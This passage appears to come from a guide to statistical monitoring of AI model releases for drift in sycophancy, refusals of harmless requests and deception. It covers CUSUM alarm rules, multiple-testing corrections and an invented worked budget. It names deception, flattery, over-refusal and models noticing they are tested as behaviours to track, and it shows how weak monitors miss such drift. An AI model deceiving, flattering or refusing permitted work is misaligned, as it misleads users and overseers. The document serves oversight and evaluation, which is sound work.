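A developer looks for drift again at every release, so the alarm rule has to allow for repeated looks and let small rises add up. Factories have long used cumulative-sum (CUSUM) charts for this. The chart keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + rate − baseline − allowance).

The allowance stops ordinary ups and downs from accumulating. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends an allowance of half the shift the tester wants to detect, which gives the shortest detection delay for a given false alarm rate.

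Suppose the sycophancy baseline is 30% and releases scatter around it with a standard deviation of 2 points, counting both test error and between-release scatter. To find a lasting rise of 2 points, the allowance is 1 point, so only the excess over 31% counts. In this invented series, the true rate rises by half a point per release:

| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
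| Measured rate (%) | 32 | 28 | 33 | 31 | 35 | 32 | 34 | 35 |
| Excess over 31 | +1 | −3 | +2 | 0 | +4 | +1 | +3 | +4 |
| Running total | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 14 |

A common alarm limit is five standard deviations, which is 10 points here, and the total first exceeds it at release 8. No single release is more than 5 points above the baseline, so a rule that required one result to be three standard deviations (6 points) from the baseline would have raised no alarm.

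According to the textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a two-sided chart with these settings gives a false alarm once in 465 readings on average. It detects a lasting shift of one standard deviation after about 10 readings, compared with about 44 for the single-result rule. For a shift of two standard deviations, the chart takes 4 readings and the single-result rule takes about 6.

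At one release every six weeks, 465 releases would take more than 50 years, so a developer who tracks one behaviour can use a lower limit and accept more frequent false alarms. A chart that detects only rises, with a limit of three standard deviations, gives a false alarm about once in 120 releases and detects a shift of one standard deviation in about 6. In the table, it would raise the alarm at release 6. With 20 behaviours, however, the lower limit would produce a false alarm on one of them about every 6 releases, compared with about every 23 for the two-sided chart with the higher limit.

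These figures assume that the tester knows the baseline. If the tester's estimate of it is half a standard deviation too low, every release looks slightly worse than it is, and false alarms come once in 38 releases instead of once in 465. A baseline estimated by averaging four releases has a standard error of half a standard deviation, which is another reason to test archived releases at the start. False alarms are also more frequent when successive releases resemble each other. For rare behaviours such as deception, the ISO standard *Control charts* includes charts for counts of events.

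### Testing twenty behaviours at once

If a tester checks 20 behaviours at the 5% level and nothing has changed, on average one will appear to have changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at each release is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so with 20 behaviours each one needs a *p*-value below 0.0025. This raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 3.02. A change that a single test would detect with 80% power now has a 41% chance of detection, and restoring 80% power takes 1.9 times as many items. Kotawala calculates a factor of 2.11 for 40 comparisons. Testing 20 behaviours over ten releases means 200 tests and requires about 2.6 times as many items as a single test, so the number of items grows much more slowly than the number of tests.

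More elaborate corrections with the same guarantee as Bonferroni often add little power, and choosing fewer main behaviours preserves more. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* simulated small evaluations with yes-or-no results and found power of 21% with Bonferroni and 22% with Hochberg's method, which relaxes the threshold when several results are strong. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026), which analyses product experiments, found a larger gain from two of the more elaborate corrections, about 4.5 percentage points more approved changes, but only when the correction covered just the measures that defined success. The paper still favours Bonferroni because the method is simple and provides valid confidence intervals for every measure.

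The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of alarms that are false to 5%, but not the chance of having any. The tester ranks the 20 *p*-values, compares the smallest with 0.0025, the next with 0.005 and so on up to 0.05, then raises an alarm for every *p*-value up to the largest one that is at or below its threshold. If several behaviours worsen together, this detects more of them than a procedure that limits the chance of any false alarm. It suits a first screen, where an alarm leads to an investigation rather than a public claim.

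### Weighing a missed drift against a false alarm

The usual 5% significance level and 80% power imply a trade-off between false alarms and missed changes that may not suit the tester. Suppose one release in ten has really worsened by 2.8 standard errors, and missing that does 20 times as much harm as investigating a false alarm. The rule with the lowest expected harm raises the alarm at 1.1 standard errors. It gives a false alarm for 13% of unchanged releases and detects 95% of real changes. Keeping the threshold at 1.96 would about double the expected harm. If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the best threshold is 2.2.

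False alarms from a sensitive test matter less if they only trigger more testing. Suppose an alarm at 1.1 standard errors leads to a second comparison on twice as many fresh items, with the threshold raised to 1.96 standard errors. Together, the two tests would wrongly flag about 0.3% of unchanged releases and still detect about 93% of real changes.

*KAISEN* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring medical prediction models, tested three cumulative-sum limits on 48 runs, and none detected every drift. It recommends setting an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance and warns that a limit with no false alarms can leave a degraded model in use for longer. A developer might reasonably accept frequent false alarms when monitoring for deception, where a missed drift could do serious harm, but only a few when monitoring refusals of harmless requests.

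### A worked plan for three behaviours

This plan covers an anchor and the ten releases after it. The prices are invented, and responses include the cost of judging.

| | Sycophancy | Refusal of harmless requests | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 30% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Items | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Responses per item | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Price per item | $5 | $1 | $50 |
| Price per response | $0.10 | $0.02 | $1 |
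| Cost of writing the items | $5,000 | $4,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of testing one release | $400 | $80 | $6,000 |

The number of responses per prompt comes from the formula. To measure refusals, the plan uses only one response per harmless request, on the assumption that a model nearly always treats the same request the same way. For deception, the assumed correlation between responses to the same scenario is 0.1, so the 6,000 responses give about as much information as 4,000 independent ones.

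Writing the items costs $59,000, and testing eleven releases costs about $71,000. Rerunning an archived release beside each new one, using only a quarter of the deception scenarios, adds about $20,000. Replacing 30% of the items and running the new ones on two archived releases adds about $22,000. Human labels for 900 responses, at $5 each, and two complete rescorings together add about $7,000. The total is roughly $179,000, about 85% of it for deception.

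The next table gives the smallest rise, in percentage points, that the suite detects with 80% power, with the drift per release in brackets. The suite tests each of the three behaviours at the 1.67% level, so together they have a 5% chance of a false alarm at each release.

| | After 1 release | After 5 releases | After 10 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, compared with the anchor | 3.1 | 3.5 (0.7) | 4.1 (0.4) |
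| Sycophancy, as a trend | – | 11 (2.2) | 6.6 (0.7) |
| Refusal, compared with the anchor | 1.1 | 1.4 (0.3) | 1.5 (0.15) |
| Refusal, as a trend | – | 3.6 (0.7) | 2.1 (0.2) |
| Deception, compared with the anchor | 0.7 | 0.7 (0.13) | 0.7 (0.07) |
| Deception, as a trend | – | 1.1 (0.2) | 0.6 (0.06) |

The smallest detectable rise from the anchor grows over time for sycophancy and refusals because distant releases agree on fewer items, which reduces the benefit of pairing. The plan assumes *V* for sycophancy grows from 0.05 to 0.12 and disagreement on refusals from 5% to 9% of items. The trend rows assume between-release scatter of 1.6 points for sycophancy, 0.5 for refusals and 0.1 for deception. Those three figures are guesses that the developer would have to replace with estimates from its own archive.

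By the tenth release, the suite would reliably detect a 5-point rise in sycophancy and a 2-point rise in refusals from the anchor, which meets the developer's targets. It falls short on deception, with only a 58% chance of detecting a doubling to 1%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 1,560 scenarios instead of 1,000, which would cost about $65,000 more to write and test. Establishing a trend is harder. If sycophancy rose by half a point per release, the trend test would have about a 50% chance of detecting the rise after ten releases.

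Whatever the suite finds, readers can judge the result only if the tester reports:

- the model ID, test date, settings, item set and judge version for every run;
- the number of independent items, the responses per item and how the items group into families;
- the change from the anchor and from the previous release, with intervals;
- the smallest change that each comparison could detect, especially when it found none;
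- every behaviour tested, and the alarm rule chosen beforehand;
- every change of items, judge or anchor, with the results of the overlap;
- how often the model mentioned being tested.
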